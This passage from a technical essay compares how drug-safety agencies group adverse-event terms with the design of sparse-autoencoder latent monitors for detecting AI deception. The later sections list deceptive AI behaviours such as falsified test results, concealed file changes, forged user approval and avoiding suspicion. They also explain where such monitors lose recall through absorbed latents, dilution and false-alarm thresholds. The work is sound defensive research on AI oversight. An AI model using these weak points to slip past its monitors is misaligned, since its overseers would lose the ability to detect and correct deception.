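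The FDA therefore advised companies to group related terms in advance where possible, and to explain which terms they had grouped and why. Choosing the group before seeing the results also makes it harder to pick a combination that gives a convenient answer. The agency considered grouping in advance especially important for syndromes that no single term describes well, such as drug withdrawal. It accepted that companies could form some groups only after the data came in. For selected serious events, it also asked for rates under both strict and loose definitions, such as heart attacks alone and all cases of reduced blood flow to the heart.

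Sources differ on which FDA document advised grouping terms such as sedation and drowsiness. Proestel and colleagues credit the 2005 guidance, while FDA slides credit *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006). The 2006 document also advises against listing every reported event on a drug's label, because long lists tend to obscure the information doctors need.

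### Coding rules that resemble absorption

In the cases above, related reports end up under different terms because people describe or code them differently. Some coding rules have a more systematic effect, in which a term regularly loses one kind of case to a more specific term. This is the closest that drug coding comes to feature absorption. Schroll and colleagues give several examples, mostly from the coding manual of 2011:

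| What the report describes | What coders record | Where the case doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis and its usual symptoms | In one of two accepted approaches, only the diagnosis | Under each symptom |
| An intentional overdose | An overdose | Under suicide attempt |
| A patient who cut her own wrist | A self-inflicted laceration | Under suicide attempt, unless the report states that intent |
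| A chlamydial infection of the airways | A chlamydial infection | Under respiratory infection |

The rule for diagnoses most resembles absorption. Suppose 20 people on a drug become short of breath, and doctors diagnose a severe allergic reaction in eight of them. If coders record only the diagnosis for those eight, the term for shortness of breath has only 12 reports. Its description is still correct and all 12 reports are true cases, but the eight most serious are missing. A general latent affected by absorption can look accurate for the same reason.

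The rules on self-harm differ from absorption in one respect. A severe allergic reaction with breathlessness always includes breathlessness, but an intentional overdose isn't always a suicide attempt, and coders aren't allowed to guess at motives. An analyst who adds overdoses to a count of suicide attempts will recover real cases but also include some false ones. Schroll and colleagues consider the rules unfortunate because they make suicide attempts much harder to detect in drug trials. The rules may have changed since 2011, because a working group updates the manual with each release of MedDRA.

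The rule for chlamydia removes the case from the count of respiratory infections, and it also puts infections of the airways under the same term as those of the genitals and urinary tract. A single coding rule can therefore split one group of infections while combining others that affect different parts of the body.

An analyst can recover most of these cases because the coding rules are published. Coders may omit breathlessness when they record an allergic reaction, so an analyst looking for breathlessness can also search for allergic reactions. A monitor's designer has no such rules and must find out by experiment which latents fire in place of others.

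Published rules also apply to every drug alike, which often protects the ratio. If coders record one suicide attempt in five under that term, whatever the drug, a drug that triples the rate of attempts will still have a PRR of about 3 for the term, based on a fifth of the cases. This protection fails when a drug's cases differ in form from those of other drugs. If all the extra attempts on a drug were overdoses with no stated motive, and so were coded under other terms, the PRR for suicide attempt would stay at about 1, however many reports arrived.

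## Standard groupings of adverse-event terms and what they achieved

Analysts can count related preferred terms together by moving up a level in the MedDRA hierarchy, using a standardised MedDRA query (SMQ), or using a list written for a particular purpose, such as the FDA's custom queries. Any of these can raise the count for a condition that coders have split across terms. Studies have had mixed results on whether grouping finds side effects that single terms would miss, or finds them sooner.

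### Why a hierarchy level is a poor substitute for a query

A high level term contains only preferred terms from one system organ class, so it can't cover a condition that affects several organs. Bousquet and colleagues give the example of anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction that can involve the kidneys, liver, heart and lungs.

MedDRA's levels may not fit a medical complaint, even one limited to a single part of the body. Proestel and colleagues point out that MedDRA groups some terms by anatomy, others by cause and others by function. Terms for abdominal pain therefore fall under at least two high level terms. One covers gastrointestinal and abdominal pains, including upper abdominal pain, lower abdominal pain and abdominal tenderness. Another covers digestive signs and symptoms not classified elsewhere, and includes "abdominal discomfort" along with hiccups, bad breath, teeth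 grinding and difficulty swallowing.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 500 people and a placebo to another 500. Thirty people on the drug and 15 on the placebo have abdominal pain or discomfort, and coders record a third of the cases in each arm as discomfort. Another 45 people in each arm have hiccups or some other unrelated complaint from the second high level term. Analysts know how many people are in each arm, so they can compare the risks directly using the risk ratio, which is the share affected on the drug divided by the share affected on the placebo.

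| What the analyst counts | Drug, of 500 | Placebo, of 500 | Risk ratio | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The high level term for pains | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pain and discomfort only | 30 | 15 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Both high level terms | 75 | 60 | 1.25 | 1.9 |

Only the middle row passes a chi-square threshold of 4. The first high level term misses a third of the cases, and adding the second brings in so many unrelated complaints that the risk ratio drops to 1.25. To get the middle row, an analyst has to select only some of the terms from each group.

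### Standardised queries and their algorithms

An SMQ is such a list, which experts compile by hand using the structure of MedDRA and the medical literature. Its narrow terms name the condition or events that very likely indicate it. Its broad terms cover symptoms, test results and other events that accompany the condition but also have other causes. An analyst can search the narrow terms alone to limit false cases, or add the broad ones to miss fewer true cases.

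An SMQ can include a symptom, a diagnosis, a blood test and a treatment, provided they all point to the same condition. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* describes much narrower groups, which contain only near-synonyms. They are intended for shortening the lists of side effects on drug labels, not for signal detection.

Ten of the 101 SMQs in a 2017 version of MedDRA also have an algorithm, a rule for which combinations of broad terms count as a case. In the SMQ for anaphylactic reaction, one narrow term is enough to count as a case. A patient without a narrow term must have broad terms from at least two of three categories: breathing problems, skin reactions such as hives, and circulatory problems such as low blood pressure.

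Suppose 10% of patients in a trial have a breathing problem, 8% have a skin reaction and 3% have low blood pressure, all for unrelated reasons. About 20% of patients have at least one of the three, but only 1.3% have two or more. Requiring at least two therefore removes most of the coincidences, while still counting a real allergic reaction that affects both the skin and the breathing. It would miss a reaction for which the doctor recorded only hives.

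In 2018 two researchers, one of them a medical officer at the FDA, tried seven of the algorithms on trial data from 107 drug marketing applications. Of the 350,550 patients who received any treatment, about 30% had at least one event on one of the seven lists. The algorithms reduced this to 1.6%, and to 1.0% when the researchers also required the combined events to overlap in time.

| SMQ | Events left after the algorithm | Events left after also requiring overlap in time |
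|---|---|---|
| Anaphylactic reaction | 28% | 18.3% |
| Tumour lysis syndrome | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| Acute pancreatitis | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Eosinophilic pneumonia | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Neuroleptic malignant syndrome | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Systemic lupus erythematosus | About 0.01% | Not applicable |

The standard algorithms do not use the timing of events. A patient who wheezes briefly on day 3 and gets hives on day 75 counts as a case of anaphylactic reaction, although the two events are probably unrelated. Requiring the events to overlap in time excludes this patient.

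Some of the reductions look excessive for a screening tool. The lupus query applies a scoring algorithm to its broad terms, but no patient in these data qualified through it, so every case came from a narrow term. The researchers suggested screening without the algorithm where it is this strict. The narrow terms weren't always reliable either. The one that produced most cases of neuroleptic malignant syndrome was "serotonin syndrome", which is a different disorder.

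A patient can also qualify twice, once through a narrow term and once through a combination of broad ones. For acute pancreatitis, the overlap between these two routes was 76%. Counting matches instead of patients would therefore overstate how common the condition was.

The algorithms discarded about 92% of the events, but nobody checked which patients had the condition, so it is unknown how many of those events belonged to true cases. Earlier work on US vaccine reports had found that some algorithmic SMQs gained specificity by losing sensitivity.

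### The FDA's custom queries

The FDA's Office of New Drugs has written 104 queries of its own for reviewing a drug's trials before it goes on sale. To choose the topics, staff ran a text-analysis program over more than 38,000 drug labels from 1960 to 2017 and picked the side effects that appeared most often. They then added rarer but serious reactions that drugs are known to cause. Candidate terms, including misspelled ones, came from a database of more than 5,000 trials. For each query, three reviewers independently sorted the terms into narrow and broad, and a working group settled disagreements. More than 80 clinical reviewers took part.

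The reviewers followed written rules, which Proestel and colleagues illustrate with examples:

| Term | Query | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal discomfort | Abdominal pain | Narrow | It is a near-synonym |
| Uraemic pruritus (itching from kidney failure) | Pruritus (itching) | Narrow | It is the same condition with a stated cause |
| Aortic rupture | Hemorrhage | Narrow | It cannot happen without bleeding |
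| Blood glucose abnormal | Hyperglycemia | Broad | The test result suggests the condition |
| Bronchospasm | Hypersensitivity | Broad | It suggests an allergic reaction, but many such reactions occur without it |
| Nausea | Migraine | Excluded | It is neither a required part of migraine nor specific to it |

The rules exclude test names without a result, such as "Clostridium test", unless doctors would order the test only for someone who has the disease. They also exclude inherited disorders and conditions of pregnancy and birth.

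A word search would miss aortic rupture, which contains neither "bleeding" nor "hemorrhage" but belongs among the narrow terms because the event guarantees bleeding. In the query for depression, the broad terms include crying, apathy, feeling guilty and suicide attempt. The reviewers had no practical way to calculate how likely depression is when a report mentions crying, so the boundary between narrow and broad depends on medical judgement. A difference in broad terms can be a reason to ask the company for more information, but it doesn't normally lead straight to regulatory action.

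The custom queries differ from SMQs in how they treat causes. An SMQ may leave out terms that name a cause other than a drug. The SMQ for acute pancreatitis, for example, omits alcoholic, autoimmune and viral pancreatitis. The FDA's query includes them for three reasons. A new drug might cause pancreatitis through the same mechanism that the term names. People with a damaged pancreas may be more vulnerable to the drug. And a doctor who knows that a patient drinks heavily may blame alcohol for something the drug did.

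Four of the queries (muscle injury, high blood sugar, low blood sugar and hypersensitivity) have algorithms that can use laboratory results and timing as well as coded events. A blood-sugar measurement could therefore reveal a case that no investigator reported.

If a query shows a difference between the drug and the control, the reviewer has to look at the individual terms inside it. The difference may come entirely from one or two terms or from a small excess in many, which can call for different interpretations. Reviewers must also read through the single terms separately, because the 104 queries don't cover all of MedDRA.

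### A check on 459 trials

The FDA tested the queries on 459 late-stage trials. For each query, Proestel and colleagues took drugs whose labels already listed the reaction, and compared the share of patients on those drugs who matched the query with the share in the control arms. A query performed as expected if the risk ratio was above 1, as it was for 93% of the narrow queries, 94% of the broad ones and 75% of the algorithmic ones.

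This test is easy to pass. A risk ratio of 1.01 would be enough, and a query unrelated to the drugs' effects would pass about half the time by chance. The narrow and broad queries did far better than that. The 75% result for the algorithmic queries is very weak evidence, because it means three of only four queries passed. If each had a 50% chance of passing, at least three would pass 31% of the time.

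The choice of test drugs also made success more likely. Drug labels draw heavily on trial results, so some of these trials may be why the label listed the reaction. Every drug in the check should have triggered the query, so the check could not measure how often the queries raise false alarms. Proestel and colleagues add that they used only the overall ratio, whereas a reviewer would also examine the individual terms, the timing, the severity and whether the drug could plausibly cause the event.

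Most importantly for the question of dilution, the check didn't compare the queries with single terms. If a drug causes insomnia, the preferred term "insomnia" on its own would probably also have had a risk ratio above 1. The FDA lists a comparison with single terms as possible future work.

### Do groups find more side effects, or find them sooner?

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, compared groups of terms with single terms. They screened FDA reports from 2001 to 2005 on 26 drugs by preferred term, high level term and SMQ, using the PRR, Gamma Poisson Shrinker and urn model algorithms. They then used a reference database of documented drug-event associations to assess how well supported each signal was.

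The researchers focused on signals for events that the drug's label didn't mention at approval but that some published evidence supported. These made up the smallest share of signals for preferred terms, a larger share for high level terms and the largest for SMQs. The order was the same for all three algorithms, although the share was smaller with the PRR than with the other two at every level.

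This result favours grouping, but it describes the make-up of the list of signals and doesn't show that grouping revealed more side effects. Suppose ten preferred terms raise signals and two of them (20%) have published support. If the ten terms form five groups of two, with the supported terms in different groups, then two of the five groups (40%) have support. The share has doubled without any new discovery. How much of the improvement arose this way depends on how the researchers matched groups to the published evidence. Pearson and colleagues also note that a group is medically vaguer than a preferred term, so an analyst has to open each group that raises a signal to find out which terms are responsible.

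PROTECT, a European research programme that ran from 2009 to 2015, tested whether grouping terms would have allowed disproportionality analysis to detect past safety signals earlier. According to the Innovative Medicines Initiative's *PROTECT summary final report* (2017), high level terms and SMQs had no overall benefit compared with preferred terms, but grouping only terms with closely related clinical meanings saved a relatively small amount of time. Hill, Hopstadius and colleagues appear to have published the same work in a two-page report in 2012.

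*How to interact with medical terminologies?* mentions separate experiments with a similar outcome. Grouping terms increased the number of signals but didn't necessarily reveal them earlier. The researchers suspected that their groups contained too many terms.

A large group of terms could fail to save time because the added terms can dilute the signal from the main one. Suppose a drug has three reports under the main term for a condition, against an expected count of 0.5, a ratio of 6. Four related terms together add one report but raise the expected count by 1.5. The group then has four reports against an expected 2, so the ratio falls to 2. Grouping helps most when reports are spread evenly over the terms, and much less when one term already holds most of them.

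### What European regulators recommend

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) applies these findings to routine screening, in which a computer regularly checks every drug-event combination in a database. It calls the preferred term a good choice for both sensitivity (recall) and precision, citing the 2012 report by Hill and colleagues, and says that no formally defined group, such as the high level term or the SMQ, has proved better for signal detection.

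That is weaker than saying that groups are worse. Still, it comes from a regulator that has its own very large database, has a direct interest in finding side effects early, and had the PROTECT results to draw on. Anyone who recommends standard groups for routine screening needs evidence that outweighs it, and the FDA's check on 459 trials can't provide that because it didn't compare groups with single terms.

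The guidance does allow analysts to combine preferred terms in one case, when the terms are synonyms and relate to an area of interest. It treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a suspected side effect in a single patient, without a specialist evaluation, might reasonably be unable to choose between them.

By this test, somnolence, fatigue and asthenia would probably count as synonyms for a patient who reports only being "tired all the time". An abnormal creatinine result and dialysis would not, even though both can indicate kidney failure, because nobody would confuse a blood test with a treatment. The test therefore groups different names for what the reporter saw, but not different signs of the same disease. An SMQ groups both, which adds more of the background that delays signal detection.

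The European Medicines Agency notes that the choice of threshold affects performance far more than the choice of disproportionality measure. It also advises organisations to test a screening system on the database where they will use it, since results vary between databases.

### Why the FDA can still group

European guidance and FDA practice do not contradict each other, because they apply to different tasks. The European Medicines Agency states that its remarks on MedDRA levels concern routine screening, and that other levels may be appropriate for monitoring a particular risk of a particular product. The FDA wrote its custom queries for reviewing a single drug's trials.

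Routine screening covers thousands of drugs and thousands of terms, and new reports keep arriving, so splitting reports across terms usually delays a signal instead of hiding it permanently. False signals are a serious problem because each one takes time that assessors could have spent on a real one.

A trial, by contrast, has a fixed number of patients. If 12 of them have the same condition recorded under six different terms, no further cases will arrive before the reviewer has to decide. The reviewer also has only one drug's data to examine, and a control arm that shows how common the grouped events are without the drug. Reviewers also need to know how frequent a side effect is, because the frequency goes on the label for doctors to read. Splitting the side effect across several terms understates its frequency, even if every term shows an excess.

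Some analysts use a group of terms to define the problem but run the calculation on each term separately. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* does this with EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected side effects. A contaminated medicine that causes blood clots might be reported as a clot in the portal vein or as thrombophlebitis, an inflamed vein with a clot. The researchers therefore defined each past concern by a higher level of MedDRA or an SMQ, and looked for an increase in any preferred term within it.

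This "any member" rule avoids lumping, because a common term can't hide an increase in a rare one. It doesn't help when every term has too few reports. It also makes false alarms more likely. If a group has 20 terms, each with an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the group has a 40% chance of at least one.

### Testing every level at once

Tree-based scan statistics deal with both problems by testing single terms and groups together and correcting for the number of tests. The analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which level fits. For each category in the hierarchy, from the narrowest to the broadest, the method compares the observed count $c$ with the expected count $E$. In one common version, the score for a category with more reports than expected is

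$$\text{LLR} = c \ln\frac{c}{E} - (c - E).$$

The score rises with both the ratio and the amount of evidence. The earlier example of twelve reports under six terms shows how it picks out the right level, if the expected counts come from the other drugs' reports:

| Category | Observed | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six terms | 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| All six terms | 12 | 4 | 5.18 |
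| Six terms plus unrelated ones | 42 | 34 | 0.88 |

The scan takes the highest score anywhere in the tree. To test whether chance could explain it, a computer generates, say, 999 artificial data sets in which the drug has no effect, and records the highest score from each. If seven artificial scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 8 in 1,000, or 0.008. Because each artificial score is also the highest in its tree, the comparison accounts for the many categories tested.

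The scan can find the six terms as a group only if the hierarchy has a category for them. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of TreeScan, a program that applies the method to MedDRA. For example, no category below the top of the tree contains lethargy, listlessness and fatigue together. "Eyelid oedema" (swelling of the eyelid) and "periorbital oedema" (swelling around the eye) are also far apart in the tree, despite their similar meanings.

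Hierarchical Bayesian models take a gentler approach to grouping. They keep a separate estimate for each term but pull it towards the estimates for related terms, a step that statisticians call borrowing. In the simplest case, if the term's own estimate is $x$ with variance $V$, and its relatives suggest a value of $m$ with variance $V_m$, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{x/V + m/V_m}{1/V + 1/V_m}.$$

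A term with few reports might have an information component (IC) of 1.5 with a variance of 1. The lower limit of its 95% interval is then −0.46, so it is not a signal. If related terms suggest an IC of 1.2 with a variance of 0.25, combining the two estimates gives an IC of 1.26 and raises the lower limit to 0.38, which is a signal.

Borrowing can also hide a signal. If the term's own IC were 2.5, its lower limit would be 0.54, which is a signal without borrowing. But if the related terms showed no effect, with an IC of 0 and the same variance of 0.25, the combined estimate would fall to 0.5 and its lower limit to −0.38. The signal is again diluted, because evidence from the unaffected terms outweighs evidence from the affected one.

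The Innovative Medicines Initiative reports that PROTECT found such models can improve signal detection in clinical trials, although they need more complex computation. Their performance depends on which terms they treat as related.

### Grouping terms by meaning

Researchers have also tried to automate the grouping. PROTECT created OntoADR, a database of formal definitions for MedDRA's preferred terms. If the definition of hepatitis B records that the disease affects the liver and that a virus causes it, an analyst can search for every term about the liver, or every term with a viral cause, wherever those terms appear in MedDRA.

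In a test on bleeding in the upper digestive tract, one OntoADR query found 71.0% of the terms it should have included (recall), and 81.4% of the terms it returned were correct (precision). A second query had a recall of 96.7% and a precision of 77.0%. These figures measure how well the queries select terms, not how many side effects an analyst would detect with the resulting list. Missing a term that coders hardly ever use would lower recall but do little harm, while wrongly including a term such as "fever" could ruin the search.

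A newer approach represents each term as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for terms with similar meanings. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) describes a system that takes the name of a condition and returns every preferred term whose cosine similarity to it exceeds a threshold. The suggested starting threshold is 0.60, and raising it returns fewer, more closely related terms. The system could match "hypoglycaemia" with "blood glucose decreased", even though they have no words in common.

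*SHIELD* (2026) goes further and describes a method that groups similar terms automatically, then looks for a difference between the treatments in a trial. On three past trials, the method recovered all the expected safety signals. Three trials with known answers are a small test, and this result doesn't show how many unexpected signals were false.

Haguinet and colleagues, who include researchers at the drug company GSK, ran a much larger test that combines similarity of meaning with Bayesian borrowing. They calculated how similar two terms are from their places in MedDRA and in SNOMED CT, a general medical vocabulary. If $I_a$ and $I_b$ measure how specific the two terms are, and $I_{ab}$ measures how specific the narrowest category containing both of them is, the similarity is

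$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{I_{ab}}{2(I_a + I_b) - 3I_{ab}}.$$

Identical terms score 1. Two terms with a specificity of 10 score 0.5 if their shared category has a specificity of 8, and 0.2 if it has a specificity of 5. When the researchers compared groups based on this measure with SMQs and expert judgement, the groups had an F1 of only 0.403, though this was still among the best results for the measures they tried.

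Each term then borrows from other terms with a similarity above 0.3, and the closest ones count most. To limit the risk of dilution, the model mixes the borrowed estimate with a vague one centred on no effect. It gives the borrowed estimate less weight if no other term is very similar, or if the term's own reports differ from those of similar terms.

The method was tested on FDA reports from 2015 to 2019 about 69 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. The known side effects were 2,337 drug-event pairs that the FDA added to labels from 2016 onwards, and a method got credit only if it raised the signal before the label changed. The comparison methods were screening each term alone and borrowing equally from all terms in the same high level group term. A lower percentage in brackets means a stricter alarm.

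| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single terms (2.5%) | 50.1% | 16.1% | 0.243 |
| Borrowing within the hierarchy (2.5%) | 55.7% | 13.9% | 0.223 |
| Borrowing by meaning (2.5%) | 57.0% | 14.5% | 0.231 |
| Single terms, looser alarm (5%) | 55.6% | 14.2% | – |
| Borrowing by meaning, stricter alarm (1%) | 51.4% | 16.4% | 0.249 |

At the usual setting, borrowing by meaning found 162 more side effects than single terms did, but it also raised roughly 1,900 more alarms, so only about one in twelve of the extra alarms was correct. Most of the gain in recall disappeared when Haguinet and colleagues loosened the alarm threshold for single terms until both methods had about the same precision. Recall for single terms was then only 1.4 percentage points lower than for borrowing.

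Borrowing by meaning detected side effects an average of 1.75 quarters (more than five months) earlier than single terms at the usual setting, but only 0.39 quarters (about five weeks) earlier than single terms with the looser alarm. Much of the apparent benefit of grouping therefore came from a more sensitive alarm, which an analyst could have used without grouping terms.

Borrowing helped most where reports were scarce. For drug-event pairs with three or fewer reports, single terms had a recall of 10.9% at the usual alarm setting and 20.1% at the looser one. Borrowing by meaning had a recall of 26.0% and a precision of 9.6%, the highest precision of the methods compared. Borrowing within the hierarchy came close, with a recall of 24.8% and a precision of 8.7%, so for the rarest reports even a crude group did better than loosening the alarm on single terms.

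## Combining latents into one monitor

A grouped monitor works much like a standardised query in drug safety, with latents in place of preferred terms. The more closely latents resemble preferred terms, the more a designer can learn from the comparison, but some of the differences are large.

### How far the comparison with drug coding holds

Human coders assign preferred terms, whereas a trained encoder determines which latents fire. The encoder is more consistent, because it always gives the same output for the same activation, while two coders may disagree about one report. But unlike the coders, it doesn't follow published rules. SAE training also penalises every extra latent that fires, while coders can usually give one report several related terms. One latent may therefore fire instead of a related one in cases where coders would assign both related terms, so a group may need latents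 whose labels don't mention the concept.

Most SAEs come with no list of which latents belong together, unlike MedDRA, which specifies the preferred terms under each broader term. The designer has to infer the groups from when the latents fire and from their decoder directions, and either can be misleading.

The statistical problem of scarce reports is the part of the drug-safety analogy that applies least to latents. A latent doesn't need a minimum count, as a preferred term does, so one strong activation on a single token can raise an alarm. Activations are also plentiful, so an operator can measure false alarms on as much harmless text as the budget allows. But confirmed cases of dangerous cognition are scarce, which makes recall hard to measure.

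Retraining an SAE is more like replacing WHO-ART with MedDRA than like installing a new MedDRA release. A few releases may move 9% of MedDRA's lowest level terms, whereas two SAEs that differ only in their random seed may share less than half of their latents.

Drug-safety results therefore don't show how much recall grouping latents would add. The European finding that standard groups are no better than single terms and the FDA's success with its queries are not evidence for or against grouped monitors. Designers can still borrow drug-safety practices such as written inclusion rules and separate narrow and broad lists.

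No published study appears to have tested drug-safety groupings on latent monitors. In the nearest work, *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) instead used SAE latents to predict which drugs cause which side effects. They gave Gemma 2 9B the names of drugs, took each latent's maximum activation over the tokens of each name, and trained a sparse logistic regression on these values. They scored it on a standard drug-safety reference set of 165 positive and 234 negative drug-event pairs. Across the set's four conditions, the classifier ranked a true pair above a false one 90% to 96% of the time.

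The latents it selected show the risk of building a group by statistics alone. Only 46.6% had labels that were even somewhat scientific, and one of the latents for acute kidney injury had a label about footwear and ankles. Berkowitz and colleagues speculate that this latent reflects conditions affecting mobility or circulation. It could also have been selected by chance, since the SAE has 131,072 latents and the reference set has only about 100 pairs per condition.

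### Gathering candidates

The designer should first define the concept and list the kinds it includes. For a coding assistant, deception might include falsified test results, concealed changes to files, insincere praise and false claims about its own abilities. Each kind needs its own examples, ideally paired with honest transcripts of the same task. Pooling the examples lets the most common kind dominate the choice of latents.

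A published ranking formula shows how this can happen. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety-related latents in a reward model, a network that scores responses while another model is being trained. They had pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected on safety grounds, and gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the latent's total outputs on preferred and rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all latents. The constant prevents a latent that fires only a few times from getting an extreme score by chance, but it also shrinks the scores of latents that respond to rare behaviour. If $C$ is 100, a latent with totals of 100 and 300 scores −0.40, while a latent with totals of 1 and 3 scores only −0.02, despite having the same proportions. If the second latent responds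 to falsified test results, which are rare in the data, it will drop out of the ranking. Calculating the scores separately for each kind of behaviour avoids most of this problem.

How well a latent distinguishes the classes matters more than how often it fires. Mallagundla and Patel compared the two criteria in monitors that label the topic of each token. They kept 150 latents in each of ten layers, chosen either by total output or by how much the average output differed between topics. On Gemma 3 4B, one of their detectors scored an F1 of 87.4% with the first set and 96.4% with the second. When the model wrote its own responses, this detector assigned a requested topic to 69% of tokens with the first set and 95% with the second. Topics are much easier to label than deception, so the gain may differ in size for deception monitors.

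The method of comparing classes seems to matter less. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind picked $k$ latents to detect harmful requests, using either the difference in average output between classes or a penalised regression, and the two methods gave similar results. Their work also directly supports using more than one latent, because no single latent separated even the training examples well, while groups of five or more came close to a linear probe trained on labelled data on familiar kinds of prompt.

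A k-sparse probe of this kind is good at finding the parts of a split concept, but it can also select latents that track accidental patterns in the data. In an early version of their dataset, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected the data, but they might not have noticed the problem if they hadn't checked what the selected latents responded to.

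A designer can use decoder alignment to find latents that absorb part of the concept. This involves taking a direction for the concept, such as the weights of a linear probe, and looking for latents whose decoder directions have a positive cosine similarity with it. Chanin and colleagues report that most absorbing latents they found had a similarity of about 0.05 to 0.15. Their cut-off of 0.025 is only a quick first filter. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so the similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02. If decoder directions were random, about 1,900 of 16,000 latents would pass the cut-off.

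Latents that fire together are another source of candidates. FDA reviewers chose some of the terms for their custom queries in a similar way, from those that frequently occurred together in the agency's report database. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls units that tend to activate together a feature family, and notes that they may represent aspects of one concept or merely related concepts. For instance, a latent for secrecy and a latent for birthdays might both fire on text about surprise parties.

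This search is weakest for absorption, where the specific latent fires *instead of* the general one. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* (2025) proposes searching for latents that have a similar causal effect but don't fire on the same token, but also describes cases where this method fails.

Ablation can then test whether the model uses what a candidate latent contributes. It is slow, and Chanin and colleagues note that it requires a prompt that reliably gets the model to do the task in a single token. Such a prompt is easy to write when the task is to name a word's first letter. For deception, the designer might ask the model whether it deleted a file and measure how ablation changes the probability of "yes". A latent that has no effect on this answer may still be a good detector, so an effect should count as evidence for a latent but should not be required.

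### Sorting the candidates

Once there is a list of candidates, the FDA's rules for narrow and broad terms offer a model for sorting it. The latents below are invented:

| The latent fires when the model | List | Matching FDA rule |
|---|---|---|
| States something it represents as false | Narrow | Near-synonym of the condition |
| Reports test results that it made up | Narrow | One form of the condition |
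| Forges a user's approval | Narrow | Event that guarantees the condition |
| Considers how to avoid suspicion | Broad | Event that suggests the condition |
| Expresses guilt over breaking a rule | Broad | Event that suggests the condition |
| Summarises a novel about a swindler | Excluded | Neither required nor specific |
| Uses a stock phrase common in evasive answers | Excluded | Neither required nor specific |

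The FDA's reviewers relied on medical judgement, but a monitor's designer can compare how often a latent fires on deceptive transcripts and on matched honest ones. A written rule might admit a latent to the narrow list if it fires at least 100 times as often on the deceptive transcripts, and to the broad list if it fires at least 5 times as often. These thresholds are conventions, like those for drug signals.

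Even a latent with a ratio of 100 would be a weak sign of deception if deception is rare. With one deceptive transcript for every 1,000 harmless ones, it would give ten wrong alarms for each correct one. In a standardised MedDRA query, a narrow term alone makes the condition very likely, so "narrow" can't have the same meaning for latents.

Several people should sort the latents independently and then settle disagreements, as the FDA's reviewers did. They should read passages from the whole range of a latent's outputs, not only the strongest. A language model could do the first pass. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the top-ranked latents from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety and kept only those rated 5, which left 32. On 500 random latents, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. Agreement might be lower for borderline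 latents, such as one for politeness that sometimes fires on flattery.

The hardest latents to exclude are those that fire whenever the topic is merely mentioned. Smith and colleagues built useful test material for this by taking harmful requests and changing the task so that the harmful words remained but the user was no longer asking for harm. They asked the model only to count the words in the text, to put it in capitals, or to give synonyms for its key words, or they placed the request in a numbered list and told the model to ignore that item. They used two of these changes in training and kept two for testing, so that a monitor couldn't score well just by learning the wording of one.

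For deception, the designer could have the model summarise, translate and proofread texts about lying, and exclude any latent that fires about as often on these as on the model's own lies. The designer should rely on this test rather than on the latent's label. A latent labelled "software testing" may have absorbed part of the deception direction, and excluding it because of its label would remove the cases that the group was meant to recover.

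Finally, the designer should give the list a version number and record its model, layer, SAE and every threshold. The designer should finalize the list before anyone sees results on the test set, for the same reason the FDA asks companies to group terms in advance. Changing any of these details creates a new version that needs testing again. Even further training of the SAE can matter. When Smith and colleagues trained existing SAEs a little longer on chat data, the best single latent became a noticeably better detector.

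A monitor with a fixed list of latents also takes less compute to run. With a JumpReLU SAE, each latent's output depends only on its own weights and threshold, so the operator can discard the other latents. Mallagundla and Patel needed 1.73 million encoder parameters for their selected latents on Gemma 3 1B, compared with 378 million for the ten complete SAEs. A TopK SAE doesn't allow this, because whether a latent fires depends on how strongly the others respond.

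### Scoring rules and false alarms

The simplest grouped monitor raises an alarm if any latent on the list passes its threshold. Its false-alarm rate grows with the list. If each of $n$ latents wrongly passes on a share $q$ of harmless transcripts, independently of the others, the group's rate is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a monitor flags a transcript whenever any of its twenty latents fires, and each latent has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor's false-positive rate is about 2.0% when the latents fire independently. Keeping the monitor's rate at 0.1% would require reducing each latent's rate to about 0.005%, which means higher thresholds and lower recall. Latents that tend to fire on the same harmless transcripts add fewer false alarms, and if all twenty always fired together, the monitor's rate would stay at 0.1%.

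Setting twenty thresholds at 0.005% each is difficult because only about five of 100,000 harmless transcripts should exceed each one, so chance will strongly affect where each threshold falls. It is easier to divide each latent's output by a typical value for that latent, take the maximum over the group, and set one threshold on that maximum. About 100 of the 100,000 transcripts will then exceed the threshold, which is enough for a fairly stable estimate. Both methods amount to the same rule, because "any latent exceeds its own threshold" means that the largest ratio of output to threshold exceeds 1. Without the division, latents with typically large outputs would cause most alarms.

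The other obvious rule is to add up the scaled outputs. Which rule works better depends on how the evidence is spread over the latents. The table shows each monitor's recall under a simple model in which the 20 scaled outputs are independent on harmless transcripts and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The single-latent monitor in the first column uses one of the latents that rise.

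| On a deceptive transcript | One latent | Maximum of 20 | Sum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
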